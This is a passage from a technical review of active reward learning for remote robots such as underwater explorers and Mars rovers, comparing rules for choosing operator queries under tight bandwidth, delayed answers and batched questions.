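Jamieson's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Human-Multi-Robot Collaborative Visual Exploration in Underwater Environments* (2024), supervised by Girdhar, develops this combination. The robots map habitats and types of terrain without prior training, then send images to a supervisor to find out which categories contain the most targets of interest. Kaeli and colleagues instead start with a small subset of the images and build a map from it, which gives the operator a quick overview during the mission.

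With seven categories, sending one photograph of each takes 5.6 million bits, or 93 minutes at 1 kbit/s, about a fifth of the eight-hour dive. Once the operator has seen an example of every category on the map, even comparisons of trajectories might work, because the operator could read on the map that one path crosses mostly category 3 and the other mostly category 5. Jamieson and colleagues did not try this, but each such question would take about 30 bits.

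Human teams already use maps to decide where to take pictures. NOAA's *Ocean Co-Exploration Through Advanced Human-Robot Interaction* describes how scientists on an expedition noticed a likely shipwreck in a sonar map of the seabed. They redirected the vehicle close enough to the site to photograph it, and images sent up during the same dive confirmed the wreck. A reward-learning robot would decide for itself where to look, instead of being redirected by scientists.

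One photograph per category is enough only if the categories divide the world as the operator does. If a category covers a whole coral colony and the biologist cares about one species in it, a typical picture may not show that species, and no single value for the category would be right. Jamieson and colleagues explicitly require that two images have similar representations if and only if people see them as similar. Girdhar and colleagues' tuning method helps meet this requirement, provided someone has annotated pictures from a similar place. At an unfamiliar site, the robot would have to use some photographs to check its own categories.

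### Choosing the form as well as the moment

The best form of question can change during a mission, and a robot could choose the form each time it asks. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) proposes a method for this. The robot knows its main task but not which actions do unwanted damage, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal, and it learns a penalty for those actions from a person.

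The person can respond in seven formats. They can approve or disapprove of actions, correct them, pick the safer of two, or demonstrate a safe action. Approvals and corrections also have annotated versions, in which the person adds how severe the damage is. In the seventh format, the robot records where the person is looking. Each format f has a cost C(f), which stands for the person's time or mental effort, and a probability ψ(f) that the person will respond. The robot has both values in advance.

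Each round has two stages. The robot first decides which situations to ask about. It sorts all situations into groups with similar features and takes more samples from groups where the latest feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks the format with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here t is the round number, n(f) is the number of times the robot has received feedback in format f, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The paper calls V(f) information gain but defines it as the mismatch that remains between the feedback and the robot's model after training, so a small V(f) counts in a format's favour. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely used. The robot retrains its model on the answers, subtracts the format's cost from its budget, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

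Anand and Saisubramanian tested the adaptive method in four simulated tasks, with software replacing the person for most formats. Across a range of budgets, it avoided damage at least as well as rules such as always choosing the format that used the least budget or the one most likely to get a response. In the navigation task, where the robot can't avoid all damage, its routes had an average cost of 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored damage and 51 for one that knew every penalty. The learner thus took nearly the same detours as the fully informed robot, although its average has a standard error of almost 14.

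The results for single formats matter as much for a distant robot. Corrections reduced damage with the least feedback, but the person had to supervise the robot constantly. Approvals needed many more answers. When the robot used two formats, the better order depended on the task. Demonstrated actions worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task with a small budget, and after them in the vase task. This suggests that mission planners shouldn't fix one order for all kinds of feedback. It doesn't contradict the proof that demonstrations should come first, because that proof concerns demonstrations followed by comparisons chosen for information gain.

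Anand and Saisubramanian's method counts only human effort, so for a narrow link it would need to count transmission time too. A photograph takes 800 seconds to transmit on the dive, while on Mars it mainly takes up a minute of the operator's time. If the method counted both, the same rule would steer the underwater robot away from photographs wherever the operator can manage without one, and would let the rover send as many as help the team to answer quickly. The method also assumes that any feedback it gets is immediate and accurate. An operator who replies once per sol can't watch a movement and interrupt it, so the rover would have to send its plan and let the operator edit it.

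### When the controller can see everything

*Remote Action Generation* (Kobus and Gündüz, 2026) achieves far larger savings by starting from a different problem, called remote reinforcement learning. A controller sees both the state of the environment and the reward. An actor at the other end of a narrow link sees the state but not the reward, and has to carry out the actions. The controller could send the actor every reward or every action, but either would take a lot of data.

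Their method, GRASP, also uses a shared list. The actor draws up a list of candidate actions from its own guess at what the controller would do. The controller has a copy of the actor's model, so it can produce the same list. It selects candidates so that the resulting actions follow its own policy, and sends only each candidate's position in the list. The actor learns from each selected action, so its guesses improve and the messages get shorter. The average message length depends mainly on how far the controller's action probabilities differ from the actor's. Messages therefore contain almost no data at the start, when both sides have identical models. They grow while the controller learns quickly and shrink again as its policy settles.

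Across 15 combinations of simulated task and learning algorithm, GRASP used on average 12 times less data than sending the actions and 41 times less than sending each reward as a 32-bit number. The saving over sending rewards ranged from 6 times to 343 times. In most tests, GRASP's controllers performed about as well as those from the other methods.

GRASP can't do the same for a rover or an underwater explorer, because it requires the controller to see at least everything the actor sees. Kobus and Gündüz list this among its limitations, because the two sides cannot train a common model without a shared view of the state. The operator of a distant robot hasn't seen the place the robot is exploring, and the robot depends on the operator to learn what is desirable there. To give the operator the view GRASP requires, the robot would have to send its images, which the link can't carry.

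GRASP also shortens the messages to the robot, but the answer to an image query is already a single bit. At every step, GRASP sends a message and its controller learns from a reward. In the experiments, a program supplied these rewards, and training ran so long that Kobus and Gündüz tested the policy only once every 10,000 steps. A Mars team that gives 60 answers a day would need more than five months to judge 10,000 steps.

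## How should the robot choose its next question?

A robot with a small query budget has far more candidate questions than it can send. On the eight-hour dive, it may take thousands of photographs, but the link has room for only 36. The robot scores every candidate, asks the one with the highest score, updates its reward model with the answer, and scores the remaining candidates again. The rules in this section differ in how they compute the score.

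Suppose a robot explorer has time for 100 more pictures and must take them all on one terrain. It knows that 60% of pictures from terrain A will be interesting. For terrain B, there is a 20% chance that the rate is 90%, and otherwise it is 10%. Terrain C is equally likely to be interesting or dull, but the robot can't reach it. The robot can ask the operator about one terrain and will get a perfect answer.

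### Random choice and uncertainty sampling

The simplest rule picks a question at random. It needs no computation, and experimenters often use it as a baseline for other rules. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, describes its worst case, in which only one of n candidate questions has any value. The robot then picks that question with probability 1/n, which falls towards zero as n grows. In the terrain example, a random choice wastes the question two times out of three, since the robot already knows about A and can't reach C.

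Uncertainty sampling asks the question whose answer the robot can predict least well. If the robot expects "yes" with probability p, the score is the entropy of the answer, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when the robot is sure of the answer and 1 when both answers are equally likely. It is 0 for A, 0.72 for B and 1 for C, so the robot asks about C.

This rule also works poorly when answers are imperfect. The robot may be unable to predict an answer because it doesn't know what the operator wants, or because the operator barely prefers one option to the other. Entropy is equally high in both cases, but the robot can learn much only in the first.

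One remedy is to train several reward models and ask the question on which their predictions differ most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tests this disagreement score as an alternative to information gain. If every model gives each answer a 50% chance, the question scores zero. In that paper's method, the robot samples random pairs of trajectories and keeps the highest-scoring pair so far, so it can stop searching whenever its time runs out. That would suit a rover that has a slow processor and must send its message at a fixed time.

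### Why volume removal can favour identical options

In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a rule called volume removal for comparisons of two trajectories, according to *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for learning rewards from preferences. The rule treats the possible reward weights as a space over which the robot spreads its probability. When the operator picks A, the robot multiplies the probability of each set of weights w by P(A | w), and so removes some probability from every w that doesn't make A certain. The rule chooses the question with the largest expected removal:

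volume removed = Σ P(answer) × (1 − P(answer))

The sum runs over the possible answers, and P(answer) is the probability the robot predicts for each one. For a question with two answers, the score is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them, and it is highest at p = 0.5. Volume removal therefore ranks two-answer questions in the same order as entropy does.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score. For example, the rover at the rock expects the operator to choose staying over driving on with probability 0.42, so that question scores 0.49. A choice between two copies of the same drive scores 0.50, so the rover would ask that useless question instead.

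The mistake comes from measuring the removed probability before rescaling what remains. With identical options, every set of weights loses half its probability. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then restores their original values.

Nearly identical options cause almost the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate and considers all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Under volume removal, the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because a perfectly accurate answer would rule out half the speeds. But nobody can tell the two apart.

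The rule has worked reasonably well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search software, which rarely finds the highest-scoring question. It tends to stop at one that scores well compared with similar questions and may be more informative than the highest-scoring one.

Volume removal also has a mathematical guarantee. Bıyık explains in the thesis that the problem is submodular, which means roughly that a question adds less the more the robot has already asked. Sadigh and colleagues used this property to show that a robot choosing one question at a time can't do too much worse than the best possible series of questions. However, the guarantee only concerns the volume removed, and identical options remove the most volume, so it doesn't ensure that the robot learns anything.

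### How information gain avoids this

The last section described information gain as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the operator's. As a formula:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The second term is the entropy that would remain if the robot knew the weights.

For the choice between staying at the rock and driving on, the robot's uncertainty is 0.98 bits and the operator's expected uncertainty is 0.76 bits, so the gain is 0.22 bits, as before. For two identical drives, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the gain is zero, so identical options get the lowest possible score instead of the highest.

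To compute the score, the robot draws a sample of weights from its posterior. For each candidate question, it works out how likely each answer is under each set of weights, then takes the two averages. Bıyık and colleagues note that this requires about as much computation as volume removal.

Letting the person also answer "about equal" stops identical options from being the best question under volume removal, and it improved learning under both rules. The third possible answer adds only one bit to the reply.

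A further extension determines when the robot should stop asking questions. The robot subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain, based on factors such as the operator's time, and stops once every remaining question has a negative score. A distant robot could include transmission time in the penalty, but someone would have to decide how many bits of information about the reward a minute of the link is worth.

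It is unclear how well choosing one question at a time works for information gain. *Asking Easy Questions* contains a theorem that a robot choosing this way can get within any fraction ε of the information from the best series of questions if it asks log(1/ε) times as many, or about three times as many for 95% of the information. But Ellis and colleagues write that this rule has no known guarantee, citing a later paper that shares several authors with *Asking Easy Questions*, including Bıyık. The theorem relies on a 1978 result about choosing a fixed set. A robot that reacts to each answer needs a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, which Ellis and colleagues say the common rules lack, so it is safer to assume that no guarantee is known.

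### The 2019 comparison

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: a simple mathematical system, driving a car, tossing an object into baskets and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch robot arm. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of true weights and simulated the answers of a person with those weights, including occasional mistakes. Both rules chose from the same 500,000 random questions. Information gain brought the learned weights closer to the true ones with fewer questions in all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than choosing questions at random.

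The researchers then tested both rules with 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one.

| Measure | Result | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| How easy the questions were, on a seven-point scale | Information gain easier in all three tasks | p < 0.005 |
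| How often people could not tell the options apart | Less often with information gain | p < 0.05 for driving, p < 0.005 for tossing |
| Which final behaviour suited the person better | Information gain preferred in driving and tossing | p < 0.05 |

The study didn't test the last row on the Fetch robot because computing the best trajectory there would have taken too long. The groups were small, and the study compared information gain only with volume removal. The results are good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal, but they don't show it is the best rule for choosing questions.

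### What an answer is worth

In the terrain example, a robot that maximizes information gain still picks C. When the operator answers perfectly, their answers add no uncertainty, so the information gain equals the entropy, which is 0.72 bits for B and 1 bit for C. Allowing for the operator's uncertainty helps the robot avoid hard questions but not irrelevant ones.

The expected value of information measures how much more reward the robot expects to earn because of the answer. In Cohn's formulation,

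value of information = average over answers of [max over plans of E(reward | answer)] − max over plans of E(reward)

To calculate a question's value, the robot finds the best plan for each possible answer, averages the rewards of those plans, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the reward of the plan it would choose now. The value can be positive only if some answer would change the plan.

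Without asking, the explorer would go to A, where it expects 0.6 interesting images per picture, compared with 0.26 at B. If it asks about B, there is a 20% chance that it learns B is good and goes there. Otherwise it goes to A. The expected result is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 interesting images per picture, a gain of 6 over 100 pictures. Asking about C gains nothing because the answer can't change the route.

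| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | The robot asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Equal | Equal | Equal | Any of the three |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0 bits | 0.72 bits | 1 bit | C |
| Volume removal | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | C |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.72 bits | 1 bit | C |
| Value of information | 0 images | 6 images | 0 images | B |

*Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012) uses a closely related quantity, Bayes risk, for agents that can't fully observe their situation. Bayes risk is the loss an agent expects from an action because it isn't sure which model of the world is right. If even the action with the lowest risk is too risky, the agent asks a person what to do. The answer to this "policy query" teaches the agent about the reward without anyone having to express the reward in numbers.

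In the terrain example, going to A loses 0.3 images per picture if B is good, so its Bayes risk is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 images per 100 pictures. Going to B has a risk of 0.40. No answer can be worth more than A's risk, the lower of the two, because even complete knowledge can only remove the expected loss. If every question would use time and energy worth more than 6 images, the robot can stop without scoring any questions.

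### Avoiding a plan for every possible answer

The value of information is slow to compute because the robot has to make a new plan for every possible answer to every candidate question. With 500 photographs and two possible labels each, that means 1,000 plans. If each takes a minute, the robot needs almost 17 hours to choose one question.

Cohn offers two ways around this. One is a hybrid rule, in which the robot makes a shortlist using a measure of uncertainty that is quick to compute, then computes the value of information only for the questions on that list. A shortlist of 20 photographs would require 40 plans, which would take 40 minutes in this example. In a simulated driving task, the hybrid found good questions quickly and came close to the best ones when it had enough computing time. The shortlist has to be long enough, because a robot that kept only the most uncertain terrain would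 keep C and drop B.

Cohn's other method starts with the question the robot would ask if it could ask anything. Cohn proves that, if the robot may ask one question with k possible answers, it loses nothing by considering only questions of the form "which of these k plans do you prefer?" The robot finds the best question of this form, then chooses the question it can actually ask whose answer would leave it least uncertain about how the operator would have answered the ideal one.

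This method suits an underwater robot whose operator can only label photographs. The ideal question would be whether to go to A or B, but the operator hasn't seen B and can't answer it. A label on a photograph of B would help the robot predict the operator's choice, unlike a label on a photograph of C. Cohn tested the method on housing recommendations, where it chose nearly the best available question when the questions were varied and at least some had high value.

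Cohn also uses housing to illustrate an irrelevant question. An assistant that is only recommending homes in Boston has no reason to ask how its user feels about high altitudes, even if it is very unsure of the answer.

### The trouble with looking one question ahead

The rules so far are myopic, meaning that the robot values each question as if it were the last. This can make it ask too few questions. Suppose the operator labels single photographs of B instead of giving a perfect verdict on the terrain. One label is worth only about 1.4 interesting images per 100, because even if the operator finds the photograph interesting, B looks only slightly better than A. Two labels together are worth about 4.5.

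If each question means giving up 2 images, a myopic robot never asks about B. A robot that plans ahead would send one photograph, and a second only if the operator liked the first. On average it would give up about 2.5 images and gain 4.5.

The robot can rarely compute an exact plan for its questions. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study agents that incur a penalty each time they observe a reward. They write that the long-term value of this information is intractable to compute even in multi-armed bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. They therefore test approximate rules, and a robot would also need one.

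### Comparing the best plans under different rewards

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, avoid most of the planning by preparing it in advance. Their robot draws a sample of possible weights and finds the best path for each. It then looks for two sets of weights, w and w′, that are both likely but whose best paths, P and P′, would be costly to confuse. Ellis and colleagues write this score in terms of rewards:

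P(w) × P(w′) × [R_w(P) − R_w(P′) + R_w′(P′) − R_w′(P)]

The robot shows the operator two paths, P and P′, and asks which is better. P is the best path under reward w, and P′ is the best path under reward w′. The score for this pair of rewards depends on the sum of two regrets: the regret of following P′ when w is true and the regret of following P when w′ is true. Two rewards that differ only over terrain C have the same best path, so their score is zero and the robot doesn't ask about C. Jamieson and colleagues developed a regret rule for image queries.

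Wilde and colleagues compared their regret rule with information gain in simulation, with ten questions per run and 200 runs per task. In a driving task with four features, information gain learned more accurate weights, but both rules led to equally good driving. The regret rule increasingly outperformed information gain as the number of features grew. In a harder driving task, the regret rule came close to the best path in three quarters of the runs after eight questions, while information gain made little progress after the sixth. In a navigation task with 19 weights, the regret rule found the best path in nearly every run after five questions.

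The regret rule's questions were also easier to answer, because the two paths in each question usually differ a lot in reward. In the simpler driving task, the simulated person answered correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% with information gain. But all the answers were simulated, and Wilde and colleagues name a study with people as future work. The rule also needs a planner that can find the best path for any reward.

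*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also measures information in bits, but the robot looks for information that distinguishes between the policies that might be best, instead of trying to learn the whole reward equally well. In the paper's example, a robot can ask a person to rate foods. Common methods ask about each food roughly equally often, although many of the ratings wouldn't affect what the robot does.

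### A test with people

A robot can also use the value of information to decide when to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), the robot computes the value of possible questions at each step and asks the best one only if its value exceeds a threshold. The robot learns in advance how to perform a range of tasks, then uses the answers to work out which one the person wants. The formula as printed puts the maximum inside the average over rewards, which would make every question worth exactly zero, so Cohn's version is the better one to implement.

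Myers and colleagues tested the rule in a driving simulation with 22 people. They compared it with random questions and with a rule that asked whenever the value of the robot's best action was very uncertain.

| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at the important decision points (1 to 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Drove the way the person wanted (1 to 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
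| Difference from the preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the same question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

With the uncertainty rule, the robot asked the same question repeatedly, presumably because the answers left its uncertainty above the threshold. People rated the value-of-information method significantly higher than random questions on every measure, but significantly higher than the uncertainty rule only on asking at important points. The study didn't include information gain, so it doesn't show whether that or value of information works better with real people. It also assumed immediate answers. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead to give people more time, and a distant robot would need to do this too.

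### Learning the reward only as far as it matters

Ellis and colleagues let the engineer decide what the robot should learn accurately. The engineer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two rewards are in the respects that matter, such as how they rank a chosen set of trajectories. The robot then picks the question after which the rewards it still considers likely should be most similar:

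score = Σ over answers of E[P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(answer)

The expectation is over pairs of rewards drawn from the robot's current probabilities, so the robot needs only one sample for all candidate questions and doesn't need to make a plan for every answer.

In the terrain example, let f be 1 if two rewards lead to the same choice of terrain and 0 otherwise. Two rewards drawn at random agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The robot asks about B because a perfect answer raises this probability to 1, whereas an answer about C leaves it unchanged. If the engineer instead measures information about the weights, the same formula gives the information gain rule.

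Ellis and colleagues tested the method on problems where the robot learns in one setting and acts in another. In one test, it asked about the movements of one robot arm and had to learn where a different arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient. In another, it used a Reddit forum about veterinary questions to learn what makes a comment well written, then applied this to a forum about philosophy. The method learned better than information gain in both tests and in a synthetic one with 15 features, by up to 85%. Software again supplied the answers in these tests.

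The method tracks probabilities over weights, which becomes difficult when the reward model is a neural network with very many weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) addresses this with an algorithm called PreferenceEKF, which trains the network on a few comparisons and records how the weights change during training. It extracts a few directions from this record and keeps probabilities only over positions along them. After each answer, it updates these probabilities with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking uncertain quantities. Updating the reward model then takes less computation, but the robot still needs some answers for the initial training and a rule for choosing its questions.

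### When information gain is the better choice

Information gain has an advantage over a rule that considers only today's routes when the robot's task may change. Suppose a path to C may open tomorrow, and the robot would then have to choose between A and C for another 100 pictures. C gives 0.9 interesting images per picture if it is interesting and 0.1 if it is dull. Knowing whether C is interesting would be worth 15 images if the path opens, while the answer about B is worth 6 today. If the robot can ask just one question, and B matters only today, asking about C is better as long as the path has more than a 40% chance of opening.

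But learning the weights somewhat better doesn't always help with later tasks. Wilde and colleagues measured how well errors in one driving situation predicted the quality of the path in others. The error in the weights correlated with later performance at only 0.28, compared with 0.92 for the error in the path. Nearly perfect weights did lead to the best path everywhere, but a robot with a few dozen questions will rarely learn them that accurately. In the navigation task, neither error predicted performance on new routes, because each weight applied to one area and the robot learned little about areas it hadn't needed to cross.

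Information gain is also practical when planning is slow, because the robot can compute it without planning for any candidate question. It doesn't depend on the robot's map either. If the robot has wrongly concluded that it can't reach C, it will assign zero value of information to a question that might matter a great deal.

Engineers who know roughly what the robot will do next can avoid some of this trade-off with the method of Ellis and colleagues, because the trajectories that define f don't have to be today's. A rover could determine which differences between rewards matter by using routes from the skeleton plan that its planners write a few days ahead. It would then ask about C if the planners expected it to go there.

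## What changes when answers come late or in batches?

The rules in the last section are for a robot that gets each answer before it picks the next question. A Mars rover with one round of questions per sol has to pick all sixty questions for its operators' hour before it sees any answers, and it has to do something useful while it waits.

When answers come late or in batches, the robot has to choose later questions without the earlier answers, and it acts on an outdated reward model until the answers arrive. The update itself gives the same result whether the answers arrive one at a time or together.

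### What a lost round costs

Suppose the rover needs to know the longest detour the scientists would accept to reach a certain kind of rock. Their limit is between 0 and 256 metres, they never make mistakes, and the rover can ask questions such as "Would you accept a detour of 128 metres?" If it gets each answer before it asks the next question, it can halve the remaining range every time, so eight questions narrow the range to one metre.

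If the rover sends all eight questions together, the best it can do is space them evenly, which cuts the range into nine pieces, each about 28 metres wide. In general, m questions in one round divide a range into m + 1 pieces, so r rounds of m questions distinguish (m + 1)^r intervals.

| Rounds | Intervals that eight questions can distinguish | Questions needed to distinguish 256 intervals |
|---|---|---|
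| 8 | 256 | 8 |
| 4 | 81 | 12 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 1 | 9 | 255 |

Going from one round to two saves 225 questions, while going from four to eight saves only four. A rover that sends 60 questions about this limit in one round can distinguish 61 intervals, slightly fewer than it could with six questions asked one at a time. Doubling its allowance to 120 questions would give it 121 intervals, whereas splitting the original 60 over two rounds would give it 961.

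People's mistakes are easier to detect in a batch. In the one-at-a-time search, every possible series of answers is consistent, so an early mistake can send the rover into the wrong half of the range without being detected. If scientists answering an evenly spaced batch accept a detour of 142 metres but refuse one of 57, the rover can detect the contradiction.

### When a batch loses nothing

The loss in the detour example arises because each question can cut the range at only one point. If questions could split the range in any way, eight sent together would work as well as eight sent one at a time. The rover could number the one-metre intervals from 0 to 255 in binary and ask one question about each of the eight digits. The answers would identify a single interval. But to answer the question about the last digit, a person would have to say whether the limit falls in an odd-numbered metre,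 which few people could do comfortably.

*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) studies questions that ask the operator which group of plans contains the best one. Some groupings are natural. For example, a rover might have to choose among four sites, at the north and south ends of a crater's floor and the north and south ends of its rim. It can send "Floor or rim?" and "North or south?" together, and the two answers identify the best site. Two questions that each compare two single sites can't guarantee this, because each answer rules out at most one site, so at least two remain.

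A robot that may ask only one question needs only to offer choices between single plans. Cohn and colleagues use a four-option case like this to prove that such choices can fall short when the robot may ask several questions. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, shows that a robot unsure of its operator's reward can likewise limit a multiple-choice question to choices between policies.

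To build a good series of n questions with k answers each, the robot first designs one hypothetical question that offers kⁿ plans. It builds this list one plan at a time, always adding the one that raises the expected reward most, which guarantees at least 63% of the value of the best possible list. Then it divides the list into groups. For three yes-or-no questions, the list has eight plans, and if the robot numbers them in binary, it can send all three questions together.

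The 2014 paper acknowledges that people would find such questions hard unless the groups match categories they already understand. Floors and rims are familiar categories, but the operator still has to work out which of the four sites is best before answering either question. The rover might as well ask "Which of these four is best?" and get both bits in one reply.

Batching questions also loses no information when the questions are unrelated. A rover with sixty separate limits to learn could ask one question about each limit every sol. After eight sols it would know every limit to one part in 256, the same precision it would reach by asking the 480 questions one at a time.

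### Filling a batch without near copies

If a robot sends the eight or ten ordinary trajectory comparisons with the highest individual scores, the questions are often near copies of each other. For example, if the best question about the detour mentions 128 metres, the questions about 127 and 129 metres score almost as well, but their answers would add very little to the first answer.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) test several remedies in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They describe each comparison by ψ = φ(A) − φ(B), the difference between the features of its two trajectories. Under the linear reward model, this difference determines how likely each answer is, so questions with similar ψ teach the robot similar things. From 500,000 random comparisons, their software keeps the 200 that score highest individually, then selects ten of them by one of four methods.

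| Method | How it selects ten questions from 200 |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the ten with the highest scores |
| Medoids | Sorts the 200 into ten clusters by ψ and takes the most central question of each |
| Boundary medoids | Does the same using only the questions on the outer edge of the set, which tend to lie farther apart |
| Successive elimination | Finds the two questions closest together, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left |

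In a simple mathematical test system with noisy simulated answers, asking one question at a time needed the fewest questions to learn the weights. Among the batch methods, successive elimination did best, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. All four did better than random questions, but with only ten runs, some of the differences between them were not statistically significant.

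In two other tasks, a simulated lunar landing and ball tossing, one-at-a-time querying did poorly and the batches did better, but these results don't show that a robot can give up feedback between questions without doing worse. The two approaches searched for questions differently. The one-at-a-time version optimised each question over a continuous range of movements, while the batch methods chose from the prepared list. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the optimiser settled on poor questions. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, accept that one-at-a-time querying would do better than their best batch method if it used the same list.

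Both papers use batches to save computing time, not to cope with a slow link. In the 2018 tests, the one-at-a-time version took 79 to 189 seconds to produce a question, and the batch methods took about four to six. This saving matters when a person is waiting in front of the robot. It matters less for a rover with hours until its next relay pass, although the rover's processor is also much slower.

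The mathematical guarantee in the 2018 paper suits a robot that has few rounds. Greedy selection and successive elimination always keep the single best question, and the proof relies on that question alone, as if the other nine contributed nothing. Each round therefore does at least as well as a round with one question. The guarantee is weak, though, and it concerns removed volume, the measure that also gives its highest score to a choice between two identical options.

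### A score for variety

The 2024 paper uses information gain instead and adds a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. With its adjustable exponents set to 1, the method gives a pair of questions the score

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − S²)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the information gains of the two questions, and S is their similarity, which is 1 if they have the same ψ and close to 0 if they differ widely. Two near copies with gains of 0.5 bits each and a similarity of 0.95 score 0.006. Replacing one with a weaker but less similar question (gain 0.3 bits, similarity 0.1) raises the score to 0.022, so the method selects the more varied pair. For larger batches, the score is the determinant of a matrix built from the same quantities. The software adds one question at a time because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from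 200.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions per task and error-free answers. The new method learned best in four tasks, and successive elimination learned best in the lunar landing task. Greedy selection came last overall.

There is less evidence from people. Both papers report a study in which ten people each answered 150 questions per task, in batches of ten selected by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. The study didn't compare batches with questions asked one at a time, and it didn't include the 2024 method. On Mars, 70 questions in batches of ten would take at least seven sols. Batches of 60 could cut that to two sols if they didn't raise the number of questions needed above 120.

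Both papers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them, since the first answers teach the robot most. This makes more sense when the total number of questions is limited and the robot's first guesses about the reward are too vague to suggest good questions. In the detour example, however, asking two questions and then six distinguishes only 3 × 7 = 21 intervals, while two rounds of four distinguish 25. A small first batch can also waste operator time on a Mars rover, because time left unused today can't be carried over to tomorrow.

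One practical advantage of a batch is that a science team can divide it among several people. Bıyık and Sadigh recommend this only if the robot doesn't need to learn one person's preferences. If a geologist and an atmospheric scientist want different things, a rover that pools their answers will learn a compromise that neither chose.

### Questions that matter only together

A myopic robot looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that would be useful together. Suppose a rover's planned drive is worth 8. A detour passes two unfamiliar outcrops, each worth 5 if the scientists find it interesting and nothing if they don't. Each outcrop has an even chance of being interesting, independent of the other.

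| What the rover knows | Expected reward of the detour | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | Planned drive |
| One outcrop is interesting | 7.5 | Planned drive |
| Both are interesting | 10 | Detour |

No single answer can change the plan, so each question alone has an expected value of zero. The two questions together have an expected value of 0.25 × (10 − 8) = 0.5, but a robot that values each question separately will ask neither.

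Delay also affects whether questions are worth asking. Suppose the time and energy spent on each question count as a loss of 0.3. If answers arrive immediately, the rover asks about the second outcrop only when the first is interesting, so it asks 1.5 questions on average. The average loss is 0.45, slightly less than the answers are worth. In a batch, the rover has to ask both questions, and the loss of 0.6 is more than the answers are worth.

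The robot could score pairs of questions instead of single ones, but this takes far more computation. With 500 photographs, there are 124,750 pairs, each with four possible combinations of answers, so the robot would have to make 499,000 plans, compared with 1,000 for single photographs. Scoring single questions by information gain still gives credit to those that are useful only together, since it counts a full bit for each outcrop, but it also rewards irrelevant questions.

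Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) treats the whole series of questions as one planning problem. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of acting in steps when part of the state is hidden. Here, the hidden part is what the person wants. The computer can do most of the computation in advance and then choose questions quickly. That would suit a rover, which could use a plan computed on Earth, but the approach needs approximations because the possible rewards and questions are continuous.

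Javdani, Chen, Karbasi and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, take a more limited approach. They group the possibilities by which decision would be good enough, then choose tests that quickly narrow them to one group. In the outcrop example, a question counts as useful if it separates rewards that require different plans, even if its answer doesn't yet change the rover's plan. They prove the method is competitive with the best possible policy, which is too hard to compute. However, the method chooses tests in sequence, so a rover with one round a sol couldn't use it unchanged.

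### What to do before the answer arrives

While a question is on its way, the robot keeps moving, and it may destroy the value of the answer. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, therefore choose the question and the interim plan together. For each combination, they add up

(reward earned while waiting) + (average over answers of the best reward from wherever the robot is by then) − (cost of asking)

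and take the combination with the highest total. The delay may be random as long as it has a known maximum, so the method could allow for the restricted sols on which a reply takes longer.

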